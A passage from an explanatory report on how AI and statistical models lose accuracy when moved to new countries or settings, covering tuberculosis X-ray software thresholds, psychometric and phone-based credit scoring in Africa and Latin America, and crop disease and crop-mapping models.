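| AUC in Vietnam | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| AUC in South Africa | 0.84–0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Threshold chosen in Vietnam | 46 (out of 100) | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Sensitivity there | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Sensitivity in South Africa at the same threshold | 66% | 83% | 76% |

All three products ranked patients at least as well in South Africa as in Vietnam but would have missed far more cases. If scores are generally lower in the new country, the AUC can stay the same while many cases fall below the threshold.

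Part of the fall may come from who counted as a case. The Vietnamese programme mostly took sputum from people whose X-rays a radiologist had already called abnormal, and relied on a single Xpert test. The South African survey used a newer version of Xpert and also cultured the samples, which probably picked up milder disease that shows less clearly on an X-ray. A clinic using the Vietnamese threshold would have missed these patients, who still need treatment.

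The consequences of keeping the old threshold, and of resetting it, can be estimated from the South African figures. Qin and colleagues modelled a group of 9,000 people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays, of whom 180 (2%) have tuberculosis. The table applies CAD4TB's published results to that group.

| CAD4TB threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | People sent for a sputum test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
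| 46 (from Vietnam) | 66% | at least 75% | 61 | at most 2,324 |
| 12 | 81.0% | 70.6% | 34 | 2,739 |
| 3 | 89.9% | 55.7% | 18 | 4,069 |

The specificity in the first row is a lower limit, because three-quarters of the South Africans without tuberculosis scored 18 or less, so no more than a quarter can have scored above 46. Resetting the threshold from 46 to 3 would find 43 more cases and require at least 1,745 more sputum tests, or about 40 for each extra case. The step from 12 to 3 requires the most tests per case, finding 16 more cases with 1,330 more tests, or 83 for each. The AUC is the same in every row, so it can't be used to decide whether the extra cases justify the extra tests.

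An unadjusted threshold can also be too low. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding*, tested a Chinese product, JF CXR-1, on 3,705 outpatients at rural clinics in Henan province. At the developer's threshold of 0.5, it had 92.1% sensitivity and 94.5% specificity. In Vietnam, the same version needed a threshold of 0.83 to match the experienced doctor, and even then it flagged 59% of people without tuberculosis. At 0.5 it would have flagged at least as many. The Chinese result overstates the software's accuracy, though, because Cao and colleagues compared the software with experts' readings of the X-rays instead of sputum tests. The developers had also trained it on about 300,000 images from Chinese township hospitals.

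The software can rank patients well across several countries. Chen, Pan and colleagues cite a study of patients with symptoms in five countries, where CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity and 70.3% specificity. The researchers had chosen the threshold using those same patients, so the result does not show that the threshold would work elsewhere.

### Scars, age and HIV

A new threshold cannot help where the software ranks patients less accurately, as it does among people who have had tuberculosis before. The disease can leave scar tissue, small nodules and shrunken areas of lung that remain visible on X-rays for years after a cure. These resemble active disease, and the software receives only the image, not the patient's history. The same shadow is more likely to be an old scar in a patient who has already had tuberculosis, so this is a relationship shift caused by an unrecorded variable.

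In Vietnam, a third of the people in the test had a history of tuberculosis. Codlin and colleagues found that six of the seven best products were significantly worse at telling who had tuberculosis in this group than among the others. The AUC of qXR was 0.86 for people without past disease and 0.73 for people with it, and ChestEye's was 0.79 and 0.63. Some of the apparent false alarms may be errors in the sputum test, since Xpert can stay positive for many months after successful treatment, but a healed lung would still look abnormal on an X-ray.

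In South Africa, qXR at a threshold of 0.5 correctly cleared 87.3% of people who had never had tuberculosis, but 37.3% of those who had had it before and no longer did. Setting a separate threshold for people with a history of tuberculosis hardly helped. To catch 90% of active cases in this group, qXR needed a threshold of 0.34, at which it still flagged two-thirds of the people without active disease. Codlin and colleagues suggest that an experienced doctor could read these patients' X-rays instead. Chen, Pan and colleagues propose comparing the new X-ray with earlier ones, which would show whether a shadow is new.

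Age has a similar effect, partly because older people have had more time to develop scars and other lung conditions. In South Africa, every product except RADIFY performed better on people aged 15–34 than on those aged 55 or over.

HIV can cause the opposite problem by weakening the immune response that makes tuberculosis visible on an X-ray. Qin and colleagues found generally lower AUCs among people with HIV, but the differences could be due to chance, and only 65 of the confirmed cases were known to have HIV. But Chen, Pan and colleagues cite a Zambian study in which sensitivity was 90% and specificity 72% in people without HIV, compared with 82% and 65% in people with it. They advise doctors never to let a low score stop them from ordering a sputum test for a patient who needs one.

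X-ray equipment may matter too. The makers of the seven best products in the Vietnamese test said their software worked with any X-ray system. But ChestEye had an AUC of 0.77 on images from one system and 0.65 on images from another, and Genki's AUCs were 0.81 and 0.72. The differences for the other five products could be due to chance. The two systems were also used on different groups of people, and 6% of one group had tuberculosis compared with 19% of the other, so the equipment may not explain the whole gap.

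### When the software is updated

Even a programme that stays in one district can end up with the wrong threshold, because a new version of the software may score the same X-rays differently. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran three successive versions on X-rays from 9,912 people in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, 99 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis. The three versions had almost identical AUCs, but a fixed threshold of 40 gave very different results.

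| CAD4TB version | AUC | People sent for a sputum test at 40 | Cases missed at 40 | Threshold that matches a radiologist's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | about 2,680 | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | 0.79 | about 4,550 | 11 | 47 |
| 7 | 0.80 | about 1,020 | 33 | 20 |

A programme that replaced version 6 with version 7 without changing the threshold would have missed three times as many cases. Staff might have welcomed the change at first, because the laboratory's workload would have dropped by more than three-quarters. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, a study from South Africa and Lesotho, also reports very different thresholds for the two versions.

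An update to Lunit's software moved the scores the other way. Chen, Pan and colleagues describe a comparison in which the update raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. Keeping the old threshold would have cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%. After the researchers reset the threshold, the new version was not significantly better than the old one.

Manufacturers generally treat the details of an update as a trade secret, so users cannot tell whether it changed the scoring or only made the program faster. Fehr and colleagues want regulators to make companies disclose such changes and tell users how to adapt. Geric, Qin and colleagues (2023) note in *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays* that newer versions had replaced all three products on which WHO based its 2021 recommendation.

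### One threshold or several

Since the best threshold depends on the patient, a programme could use more than one. Sung and colleagues tested this with qXR in Uganda, where they X-rayed 52,835 people at health facilities, markets and transport hubs. Tuberculosis was about four times as common in men as in women, and older people had more abnormal X-rays from other causes. The same score therefore meant a higher risk for a young man than for an older woman.

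The researchers looked for the score at which 2% of people in each group would test positive, so that the laboratory would need about 50 tests to find one case. That score was 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women. Using these four thresholds caught 76.9% of cases, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold of 0.65 with the same specificity. The gain of about two cases in every hundred was barely distinguishable from chance, although asking people their age and sex would cost a programme almost nothing.

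Lowering the threshold for everyone from the manufacturer's recommended 0.5 to 0.1 made a larger difference. Estimated sensitivity rose from 79.1% to 89.9%, and specificity fell from 94.8% to 83.6%.

Staff did not ask for sputum from people who scored below 0.1, who made up 83% of the total. For these estimates, Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of that group had tuberculosis. If the true figure were 0.3%, sensitivity at the manufacturer's threshold would be only 65.6%.

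### How a programme in Manila set its threshold

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières screens people for tuberculosis from a truck in Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the charity's staff chose a threshold for version 7 of CAD4TB without first running a full accuracy study.

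The staff started with 641 stored X-rays from the months before they had the software. Radiologists had referred 224 of the people X-rayed, or 35%, for a sputum test. The staff ran the X-rays through CAD4TB, ranked the scores and found that the 224th highest was 27.03. With a threshold of about 27, the software would refer as many people as the radiologists had. The staff chose 25, to be cautious.

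The other limit was the laboratory, which could handle 30 referrals a day from the software. The truck could screen up to 87 people a day, so the programme could refer at most about 35% of them. In the first two weeks, the software referred 37.5%, so the staff raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, they found that only 7 of the 473 people who had scored from 28 to 31 had tested positive, and they raised the threshold again, to 32. On the data collected up to then, this change would have avoided 402 of 2,218 tests and missed 7 of 340 cases.

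The manufacturer recommended a threshold of 60. It would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 26%, which the team considered unacceptable.

Staff took sputum from people who scored below the threshold only if they had symptoms or a radiologist overruled the software. They could therefore count the cases they would lose by raising the threshold, but not all the cases they might gain by lowering it. The 340 cases are all among people who scored 28 or more, so the true share missed at any threshold is higher than the measured share by an unknown amount.

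### Programmes without the data to recalibrate

Telling every programme to set its own threshold may be asking too much of the places that need the software most. Geric and colleagues accept that users should calibrate with local data, but say some sites lack the data and the money. A calibration study is a heavy burden before screening has begun. It is also easy to get wrong, and frequent software updates mean repeating it. WHO has published a toolkit for such studies. Carnimeo and colleagues consider these studies the most rigorous approach but impractical for some programmes.

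One option is the Manila method, which needs only a few hundred stored X-rays, a record of which patients the radiologists referred, and an estimate of the laboratory's capacity. But it assumes that the radiologists referred roughly the right number of people. In the Chinese clinics, local radiologists identified active tuberculosis in 51 patients, while the expert panel counted 76 cases. A threshold set to flag 51 people would have missed at least 25 of those cases, however well the software ranked the patients.

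A small pilot can avoid copying the radiologists' mistakes. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, an earlier study from rural South Africa, recommends testing the sputum of everyone in the pilot, whatever their score. Chen, Pan and colleagues would also accept testing only a random sample of the low scorers, with a statistical correction for those not tested. This requires fewer tests and still provides a measurement where Sung and colleagues had to guess.

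When the software is updated, a programme that has kept its X-rays and sputum results could run the old images through the new version and use the results to set a new threshold, without recruiting new patients. Fehr and colleagues raise this possibility but say it is unclear whether it can replace a new pilot. Rerunning old images should at least reveal a shift as large as the one between versions 6 and 7 of CAD4TB.

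Qin and colleagues want a permanent international centre to test each new product and version and publish the results. The centre could spare poorer programmes much of the work of choosing a product and warn them when an update changes the scores. But the patients in its tests would still differ from those the programmes screen, and it could not determine how many sputum tests a district laboratory can afford for each extra case found.

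## Credit scores built on borrowers and phone users in other countries

The tuberculosis software generally ranked patients as well in the new country as in the old one, so a new threshold could recover most of the missed cases. Models that estimate people's wealth or how likely they are to repay a loan can become worse at ranking people when used in a new country. In one experiment with phone records, a model explained a third of the variation in people's wealth in its original country and a twentieth in another. The evidence on lending is harder to interpret, partly because companies disclose little about their scoring models.

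### Scoring people who have never borrowed

Banks normally judge applicants by how they repaid earlier loans. Credit bureaus collect those records from lenders, and a statistical model, often called a scorecard, converts them into a score. This doesn't work for someone who has only ever borrowed from relatives or a local moneylender. About 3 billion people lack an adequate credit history, according to *Cracking the Credit Code* (2026), an industry survey by IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm. The survey covers 448 firms that score people using other kinds of data. Most use payment records, and some use phone activity or personality tests.

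A company called the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab (EFL) developed a psychometric test for small-business owners, borrowing from the tests that employers give to job applicants (Arráiz, Bruhn and Stucchi, 2016, *Psychometrics as a Tool to Improve Credit Information*). EFL compared the answers of people who had defaulted on a loan with those of people who had repaid. The questions covered personality, intelligence and integrity. An applicant might have to say whether they agreed with "I am a leader in most groups", or repeat a string of digits from memory. EFL theorized that personality and intelligence affect whether a business earns enough to repay, while honesty affects whether its owner is willing to.

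Phone records require no test, because the operator already logs who called whom, when, for how long and from which mast. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2019) studied 7,068 customers whom a South American phone company had moved from prepaid plans to monthly bills. They turned the customers' earlier call and text logs into about 5,500 indicators, including how much a customer's usage varied, whether it followed a monthly cycle, which might mean a regular salary, and how often people returned the customer's calls.

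About 11% of the customers failed to pay. For customers with a credit-bureau file, the phone-based models had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.76, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for models that used the file. The phone-based models did about as well for customers with no file. The researchers fitted and tested the models on customers of the same company in the same country, so the results show that phone records can predict repayment, but not that a model fitted in one country can work in another.

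Such studies are limited because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The South American company reduced this problem by offering monthly billing to customers with good, bad or no credit histories, which few lenders do.

Some lenders use the score to approve loans automatically. According to IFC, Eshandi does this for very small loans in Zambia when the applicant's score is above 0.9. A fixed cut-off could fail in another country for the same reason a tuberculosis threshold could, even if the model still ranked applicants correctly.

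### An African scorecard in Peru

In *Improving Credit Risk Analysis with Psychometrics in Peru*, Klinger, Khwaja and LaMonte (2013) tested whether a psychometric scorecard built on one continent could predict repayment on another. They built it from data on loans to small-business owners in Kenya, South Africa, Ghana and Nigeria. A statistical procedure selected 20 predictors of repayment, 18 psychometric and two demographic. On the African data, the scorecard had an AUC of 0.66.

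They then applied it to 275 clients of Financiera Confianza, a Peruvian microfinance lender, without adjusting it using Peruvian data. The clients had taken a shortened version of the test at three branches between May and December 2012. The researchers checked the clients' repayments to the lender over the next six months. For 254 of the clients, they also had records from the national financial regulator, which showed late payments to any lender and to other creditors such as utilities.

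| Who counts as a defaulter | Defaulters | AUC in Peru | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days late with Financiera Confianza | 35 of 275 | 0.56 | 0.46–0.66 |
| 60 days late with Financiera Confianza | 9 of 275 | 0.58 | 0.38–0.78 |
| 90 days late with Financiera Confianza | 7 of 275 | 0.53 | 0.31–0.75 |
| 30 days late with any creditor | 101 of 254 | 0.58 | 0.51–0.65 |
| 60 days late with any creditor | 42 of 254 | 0.59 | 0.49–0.69 |
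| 90 days late with any creditor | 29 of 254 | 0.60 | 0.49–0.71 |

The AUCs come from Klinger and colleagues, and the intervals from the standard Hanley–McNeil formula. With so few defaulters, most of the results are inconclusive. The interval in the first row includes both 0.50, the AUC of random guessing, and 0.66, which would mean that the scorecard worked as well after the move as before it.

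Only the row with 101 defaulters is precise enough to be informative, and it suggests that the scorecard ranked Peruvians slightly better than chance and slightly worse than it had ranked Africans. But being 30 days late with any creditor is a loose definition of default. Klinger and colleagues admit that it would count one of their own spouses as a defaulter, over a disputed $5 fee on a cancelled credit card. The African figure is also uncertain, because Klinger and colleagues appear to have measured it on the same borrowers they used to build the scorecard. That usually makes a model look better than it is, so part of the apparent drop may have nothing to do with Peru.

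An AUC just below 0.6 has limited practical value. If the lender had turned away the lowest-scoring fifth of its clients, the share of remaining clients who fell 60 days behind with any creditor would have dropped from 17% to 15%. The lender would have refused about 51 people, including 12 defaulters and 39 people who were going to repay. Refusing 51 people at random would have avoided about eight defaulters.

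The paper's abstract gives a more favourable impression, reporting a Gini coefficient (2 × AUC − 1) of 20% to 40%. The 20% figure is the best of the six results in the table. The 40% figure comes from a different scorecard, which the researchers fitted to the Peruvian clients and then tested on the same people. They chose its predictors from 66 candidates and acknowledge that pure noise could have produced the result.

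### What else differed besides the country

The Peruvian clients ran much smaller businesses than the African clients. Their average loan was $2,300, compared with about $6,200 in South Africa and $31,100 in Nigeria. Their median monthly revenue was $1,071, while the medians in the four African countries ranged from $2,945 to $13,206. A scorecard built on small firms in Kenya might also have lost accuracy when applied to market stalls there.

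The memory test shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Financiera Confianza's clients recalled three digits on average, compared with five to seven in the African countries. But clients of another Peruvian lender, who had larger businesses, recalled five, the same as borrowers in Ghana and South Africa.

Some answers may also have meant different things in different places. Klinger and colleagues compared how seven of the personality statements related to business revenue in eight countries. Agreeing with "I rarely live up to my own performance standards" was associated with lower revenue in every country except Ghana. The other six statements had no consistent relationship with revenue. Age and sex, which lenders routinely use, were just as inconsistent. These comparisons used revenue rather than repayment, and some of the variation is probably chance.

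The researchers tested only clients whom Financiera Confianza had already approved, and its screening was strict. Only 1.64% of its lending was non-performing, against an average of 5.17% for similar companies. Approved clients resemble one another more than applicants do, so they are harder for any further test to rank. Klinger and colleagues reasonably count whatever accuracy remained as an addition to the lender's own checks. But their results don't show how well the test would work for the people the lender had refused, whom it was supposed to help.

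The clients also knew that their answers would not affect their standing with the lender. Someone whose loan depends on the test has more reason to give answers that make them seem creditworthy.

Finally, the researchers were not independent of the product. Arráiz and colleagues describe the Peruvian paper as the work of EFL researchers, and EFL hired the staff who ran the last phase of testing. This does not make the numbers wrong, and the paper reports most of its weaknesses, but it makes the independent follow-up more valuable.

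### Adapting the test to local borrowers

Arráiz and colleagues ran that follow-up at Peru's fifth-largest commercial bank, where 1,993 loan applicants took EFL's test between March 2012 and August 2013. The bank lent to anyone who passed either the test or its conventional credit check, so the researchers could track repayment by some borrowers whom one of the two methods would have rejected.

For people with a credit history, the test added useful information. Of those who passed both the conventional check and the test, 14.5% fell more than 90 days behind with some lender in the following year, compared with 23.1% of those who passed the check but failed the test. But the test was a poor substitute for the credit history. Of those who failed the check but passed the test, 44% fell that far behind.

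The results were less clear for people without a credit history. Among those the conventional check had accepted, about 20% fell more than 90 days behind, whether or not they had passed the test. Arráiz and colleagues also conclude that a bank could use the test to lend, at no added risk, to people without a history whom the conventional check had rejected. But their sample included only 16 such people, so the group's true default rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 26 percentage points lower to 18 points higher than that of conventionally approved applicants.

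At first, the bank used scores from a model that EFL had built on data from several African countries. Once enough Peruvian results had come in, EFL gave the bank's own data more weight and rescored the applicants. The new scores were better at identifying risky borrowers among people the bank would have accepted anyway, but no better at finding good borrowers among those it would have refused. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of imported and adapted scores on the same people. It favours adaptation, although EFL may have fitted the new model partly to the same borrowers the researchers used to test it.

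A much larger study shows that tests of this kind can predict default in several countries. *Psychometric Credit Scoring in Latin America* (Fine, 2025) uses data on 26,638 borrowers in five countries and reports AUCs from 0.629 to 0.767. Default rates fell steadily as scores rose. All of these AUCs exceed the African scorecard's best result in Peru, 0.60.

But the abstract doesn't specify whether all five countries used the same scorecard weights or each had its own. If the weights were the same, the study is good evidence that a scorecard can transfer between Latin American countries. If Fine refitted them for each country, it shows only that the same kind of questions can work when a lender has local repayment data. Either way, the study doesn't test a transfer as distant as the one from Africa to Peru.

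### Phone records in Rwanda and Afghanistan

A cleaner experiment used phone records to predict wealth. In *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data* (2018), Joshua Blumenstock of the University of California, Berkeley, studied 856 Rwandans surveyed in 2009 and 1,234 Afghans surveyed from 2015. All of them owned phones and had answered questions about their possessions and living conditions. He summarised each person's last two months of phone use in roughly 350 measures, such as the total length of their calls and the number of masts they had used, and trained a separate model for each country.

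The Rwandan model explained 33% of the variance in wealth among Rwandans whose data had not been used to build it, where 100% is perfect prediction and 0% is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The Afghan model, built with the same method, did about as well on Afghans. When Blumenstock tested each model on the other country, the Rwandan model explained only 5% of the variance among Afghans, and the Afghan model explained only 7% among Rwandans.

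Blumenstock suggests that a custom called the missed call could cause this kind of failure. In many countries, a person who can't afford a call rings a richer friend and hangs up before the friend answers, so that the friend will call back and pay. There, many brief unanswered incoming calls, each followed by a call back, suggest that the phone's owner is better off than the people around them. Where nobody follows the custom, the same pattern may only mean that the owner often misses calls.

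This is a relationship shift, so collecting more data in the first country would not correct it. Björkegren and Grissen used returned calls as a sign of strong social connections, and a credit model that relies on this sign could make the same kind of error when transferred to another country.

The missed call is only an illustration, and Blumenstock did not measure how much of the loss came from customs like it. The two groups differed in many other ways. The Rwandans came from every district of their country, and only about 10% of the population subscribed to the phone network at the time. The Afghans were male heads of household in two provinces, and around 70% of Afghans had phones. The surveys were six years apart. Blumenstock also weighted the possessions in the wealth index separately for each country, so the models were predicting slightly different things.

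### Predicting who will use mobile money

In a second experiment, reported in *Predictors without Borders*, Khan and Blumenstock (2016) used the same method in Ghana, Pakistan and Zambia to try to predict who would use mobile money, a service for sending and storing money by phone. In each country, they drew 10,000 people from each of three groups: non-users, people who had used the service at least once, and people who used it every month. They generated about 3,000 measures from ten days of phone activity and looked at what each person did over a later three-month period.

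Models trained and tested in the same country were right 71–78% of the time in Ghana and Zambia, but only 58–59% of the time in Pakistan, where guessing would have scored about 50%. A model trained in Ghana did quite poorly in both Zambia and Pakistan. Measures of the structure of a person's contact network were most useful in Ghana and Pakistan, while measures of the geographic spread and variety of their contacts were more useful in Zambia. Khan and Blumenstock found very few measures that ranked near the top in all three countries.

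The weak result in Pakistan may have come from the labels. Shopkeepers there often use mobile money to add credit to a customer's phone, and the records then show the customer as a mobile-money user. The model was therefore trained to identify mobile-money users by their phone use, even though some of the people labeled as users had never used the service themselves. An engineer who knew about the custom could have removed those transactions, but the researchers had deliberately used the same definitions everywhere.

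Neither experiment predicted loan repayment. Blumenstock notes that digital lenders use almost identical methods to predict repayment instead of wealth, so the same weakness is likely, though its severity is unknown.

### How much local data a model needs

If phone-based models have to be trained on data from local people, developers need to know how many people to include. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) trained separate models in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo, and varied the number of people in the training data. They did not test models from one country in another.

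Surveying about 1,000 people was enough to build a reasonably accurate model of wealth. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people, then more slowly, and was still improving beyond 4,000. A government planning a welfare programme can afford a survey of that size. A lender needs data on loans whose outcomes it knows, which is more expensive to get. The 7,068 customers in Björkegren and Grissen's study included nearly 800 who had not paid.

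Local data did not guarantee a good model, either.

| Country | People surveyed | Who they were | Correlation between predicted and actual wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togo | 4,345 | National sample | 0.59 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 773 | National sample | 0.44 |
| Malawi | 5,469 | Residents of the five largest cities | 0.42 |
| Afghanistan | 528 | Rural households in one province | 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.20 means that the Afghan model explained about 4% of the variance in wealth. Although it was trained on local households, it did no better than the Rwandan model had done on a different group of Afghans. A model may therefore perform poorly abroad because people there are harder to tell apart by wealth, rather than because it was moved.

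Aiken and colleagues found the same effect inside Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, where the correlation was 0.44 to 0.60 for the national samples but 0.32 to 0.37 among rural people alone. A model tested on a whole country gets much of its accuracy from separating city dwellers from villagers, which would not help a lender that serves only villagers. Income, which matters to a lender, was almost impossible to predict in any of the countries (correlations of −0.01 to 0.03).

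### How lenders enter new countries

Lenders rarely publish how their models perform when used in another country. The clearest account of a deliberate transfer is *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring*, by Skyler Speakman of IBM Research Africa. It describes how to launch a phone-based credit score in a country where nobody has yet taken out that kind of loan, so the lender has no repayment records there. The lender does have phone data for three groups: all customers in the original country, the customers there who chose to borrow, and all customers in the new country. The lender uses these data to estimate what borrowers in the new country will look like, then adjusts the original repayment data to match.

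"Covariate shift" is another name for an input shift. The adjustment accounts for differences such as more young people or fewer long calls in the new country. It still assumes that a given pattern of phone use predicts repayment equally well in both countries, which the missed-call custom would violate. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports that Speakman and colleagues used data from one East African country to deploy a phone-based loan product in another. Neither source reports how well the new borrowers repaid.

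The lending apps provide even less evidence. Branch opened in Kenya in March 2015, in Tanzania in April 2016 and in Nigeria in March 2017, but FinMark Trust's *i2i Branch Case Study* gives only a combined default rate of about 7% for the three countries. Tala, another large lender in Kenya, tested loans in Tanzania and then stopped lending there. Business Today, a Kenyan news site, reported that the company gave no reason beyond a review of its operations. High default rates or a difficult business climate could explain the decision. Tala now advertises a scoring system that improves with "every new market", which suggests that the system combines data from several countries, but Tala offers no comparison with a purely local model.

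Nubank, the Latin American digital bank, instead used the same method in two countries but trained a separate model for each. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes a system that processes customers' transactions much as a language model processes text. The bank's engineers first trained it on 203 million records from one country and improved the AUC of their default predictions by 1.25% relative to the existing model. They then trained a new model with the same design entirely on a second country's transactions, and the improvement there was 1.81%. These gains are relative to each country's earlier model, so they don't show how the first country's model would have performed in the second. A lender also needs a great many customers to use this approach, and Nubank has to wait six months to learn whether each prediction was right.

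### Default and hardship in Kenya and Tanzania

Phone-based lending has spread furthest in East Africa. In Kenya, 32% of adults now borrow from mobile-money providers, and Mwesigwa and colleagues cite default rates on digital loans of up to 40%. The most detailed figures on borrowers come from surveys in the late 2010s by CGAP, a research partnership based at the World Bank, and its local partners. CGAP reported digital borrowers' answers in *A Digital Credit Revolution* and *It's Time to Slow Digital Credit's Growth in East Africa*.

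| Share of digital borrowers who | Kenya | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|
| had repaid a loan late | about half | about half |
| had defaulted | 12% | 31% |
| had bought less food in order to repay | 20% | 9% |
| had borrowed more to pay off a loan | 16% | 4% |
| had met unclear costs, unexpected fees or unexpected withdrawals | 19% | 27% |

CGAP also analysed more than 20 million loans made in Tanzania over 23 months, averaging less than $15 each. Borrowers defaulted on roughly a fifth of them. CGAP's *How Regulators Can Foster More Responsible Digital Credit* reports a default rate of nearly 40% on first loans of less than about $5, and that about 3% of borrowers took five loans and repaid every one late, at average annual rates above 700%.

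CGAP did not record which lenders, if any, used a model built in another country, so the table can't show whether credit models failed when moved from Kenya to Tanzania. Phone-based lending started in Kenya and spread to Tanzania, where more than twice as many borrowers say they have defaulted. But Kenyans were more likely to cut back on food or borrow again. Kenya's problems also can't be blamed on models imported from a neighbouring country. M-Shwari, which started the market there in 2012, used a simple rule based on customers' mobile-money activity.

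CGAP blames weak credit screening for the defaults on small first loans. A locally built model could have the same weakness, because first-time borrowers have no repayment record. Some lenders seem to have accepted the losses and covered them with high charges. Unclear loan terms may also have caused some of the defaults, since borrowers who reported them were more likely to repay late or not at all. CGAP's *Helping or Hurting* reports that default was common in every group of Tanzanian borrowers. Even among those with a job or a university education, a quarter had defaulted.

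The effect of the loans on borrowers is also disputed. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit* notes that rigorous evaluations have not found harm to the average customer. It also cites a report that credit bureaus had listed 3.2 million Kenyans as bad payers by 2020, mostly because of digital loans. A listing can shut a person out of cheaper credit, so a minority of borrowers can be seriously harmed even if the average customer is not.

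To show that imported scoring caused any of this harm, someone would have to score the same applicants with an imported model and a local one, then compare how they repaid. The lender would also have to approve some applicants whom both models rejected, as the South American phone company in effect did. Otherwise, people whom the imported model wrongly rejects never appear in default figures or surveys of borrowers.

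## Crop diagnosis and farming advice away from the conditions they were tested in

Farmers can photograph a sick plant and get a diagnosis from an app, or ask a chatbot how much fertiliser to use. Diagnosis apps often have the same trouble as Google's eye-screening software, because photographs from working fields differ from the training photographs. The problem with chatbots is more like that of the phone-based credit models, because the right answer to a question can change from place to place.

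### Leaf photographs from the laboratory and the field

Researchers commonly report accuracies of 84% to 99.8% for models that recognise crop diseases. The most popular collection for training and testing them is PlantVillage, which contains 54,306 American photographs of leaves against plain backgrounds. *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model trained on these photographs recognises diseases in PlantDoc, a much smaller collection of cluttered field photographs from India. It measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its diagnoses that are correct.

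| Training photographs | F1 on PlantVillage | F1 on PlantDoc |
|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | 99.1 | 12.9 |
| PlantDoc | 34.1 | 58.1 |
| Six collections from five countries, including both of these | 98.9 | 39.6 |

The model trained on PlantVillage often failed to identify even the crop in the field photographs. Nalwanga and colleagues present the rise from 12.9 to 39.6 as a benefit of more varied training data. But the combined training set included photographs from PlantDoc, and a model trained on the PlantDoc photographs alone scored 58.1. Adding roughly 130,000 photographs from other collections made the model worse at the local task, perhaps partly because they increased the number of possible crops and diseases.

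This test changed both the country and the style of photograph, so it can't separate their effects. A mismatch in style alone may cause a large drop in performance. *AgriPath* (2026) reports F1 scores above 91 for models trained and tested on a mixture of laboratory and field photographs. Models trained only on field photographs scored up to 78.8 on other field photographs but about 13 on laboratory ones.

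### A cassava app in Tanzania

PlantVillage Nuru is a free phone app that diagnoses problems in cassava, a staple root crop in much of Africa, and works without an internet connection. PlantVillage, a project at Penn State University, developed it with international agricultural organisations. The developers trained it on 2,756 photographs from fields in coastal Tanzania, so they built it for the region from the start.

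*Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2020) tested the app on 170 photographs from a farm in Mkuranga, south of Dar es Salaam. Ten cassava experts had agreed on the correct answers. The researchers showed the same photographs to farmers and to extension officers, who bring research findings to farmers.

| Who made the diagnosis | Average accuracy |
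|---|---|
| Researchers trained in cassava diseases | 86% |
| Nuru, June 2020 version | 65% |
| Extension officers with training | 49% |
| Nuru, March 2018 version | 40% |
| Extension officers without training | 32% |
| Farmers with training | 23% |
| Farmers without training | 12% |

The paper's abstract gives ranges of 40–58% for extension officers and 18–31% for farmers, which fit the trained groups. The 2018 version's accuracy also varied by phone, from 30% on one model to 54% on another. The 2020 version scored between 62% and 68% on all five phones tested. On the only phone used in both years, accuracy doubled from 34% to 68%.

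The researchers separately tested the app in the field on six leaves from each of 50 plants. Its diagnosis was correct for only 49% of the leaves, and for about 21% of those on plants with brown streak, a viral disease. One reason is that a sick plant can have healthy-looking leaves. Brown streak shows mainly on the lower leaves, while damage from green mites shows mainly on the upper ones.

Checking three upper and three lower leaves worked much better. The abstract gives an accuracy of 74–88% with six leaves, while the detailed results are 93% for plants with mosaic disease (also caused by a virus), 73% for brown streak and 93% for mite damage. The developers then built the six-leaf check into the app. The gain came from a better procedure, much as eye drops and repeat photographs helped the Indian eye-screening sites.

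Those detailed results cover only unhealthy plants. The app misjudged 10% of leaves on healthy plants. If one flagged leaf were enough to diagnose a plant as diseased, and the errors were independent, checking six leaves would misdiagnose 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of healthy plants. Farmers control both viruses partly by pulling up infected plants, so a false alarm could lead them to destroy a healthy one. The test included only five healthy plants, too few to measure the false-alarm rate reliably.

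Mrisho and colleagues measured the Nuru app's accuracy only in Tanzania. In western Kenya, they studied whether using the app taught people to recognise diseases, and two weeks of use made no significant difference to extension officers' scores. The results show a gap in accuracy between single photographs and whole plants, but they do not show how the app would perform in a country with other cassava varieties.

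### Crop maps and yield estimates in other countries

Cross-border tests are more common for models that analyze satellite images. Governments use these models to estimate which crops are growing and how much food the harvest will yield. Many of the countries that most need these estimates have few field records for training a model, so developers try to use models trained elsewhere.

*Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (2026) describes a test of crop-mapping models trained in the United States or India and then used in the other country. Models using embeddings, lists of numbers into which a Google model condenses satellite data, performed well within each region. But a model trained on American fields labelled 96% of Indian fields as maize, including 96% of the rice fields, and a model trained in India labelled every American field as wheat. Models that used simpler measures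 of field greenness kept more of their accuracy.

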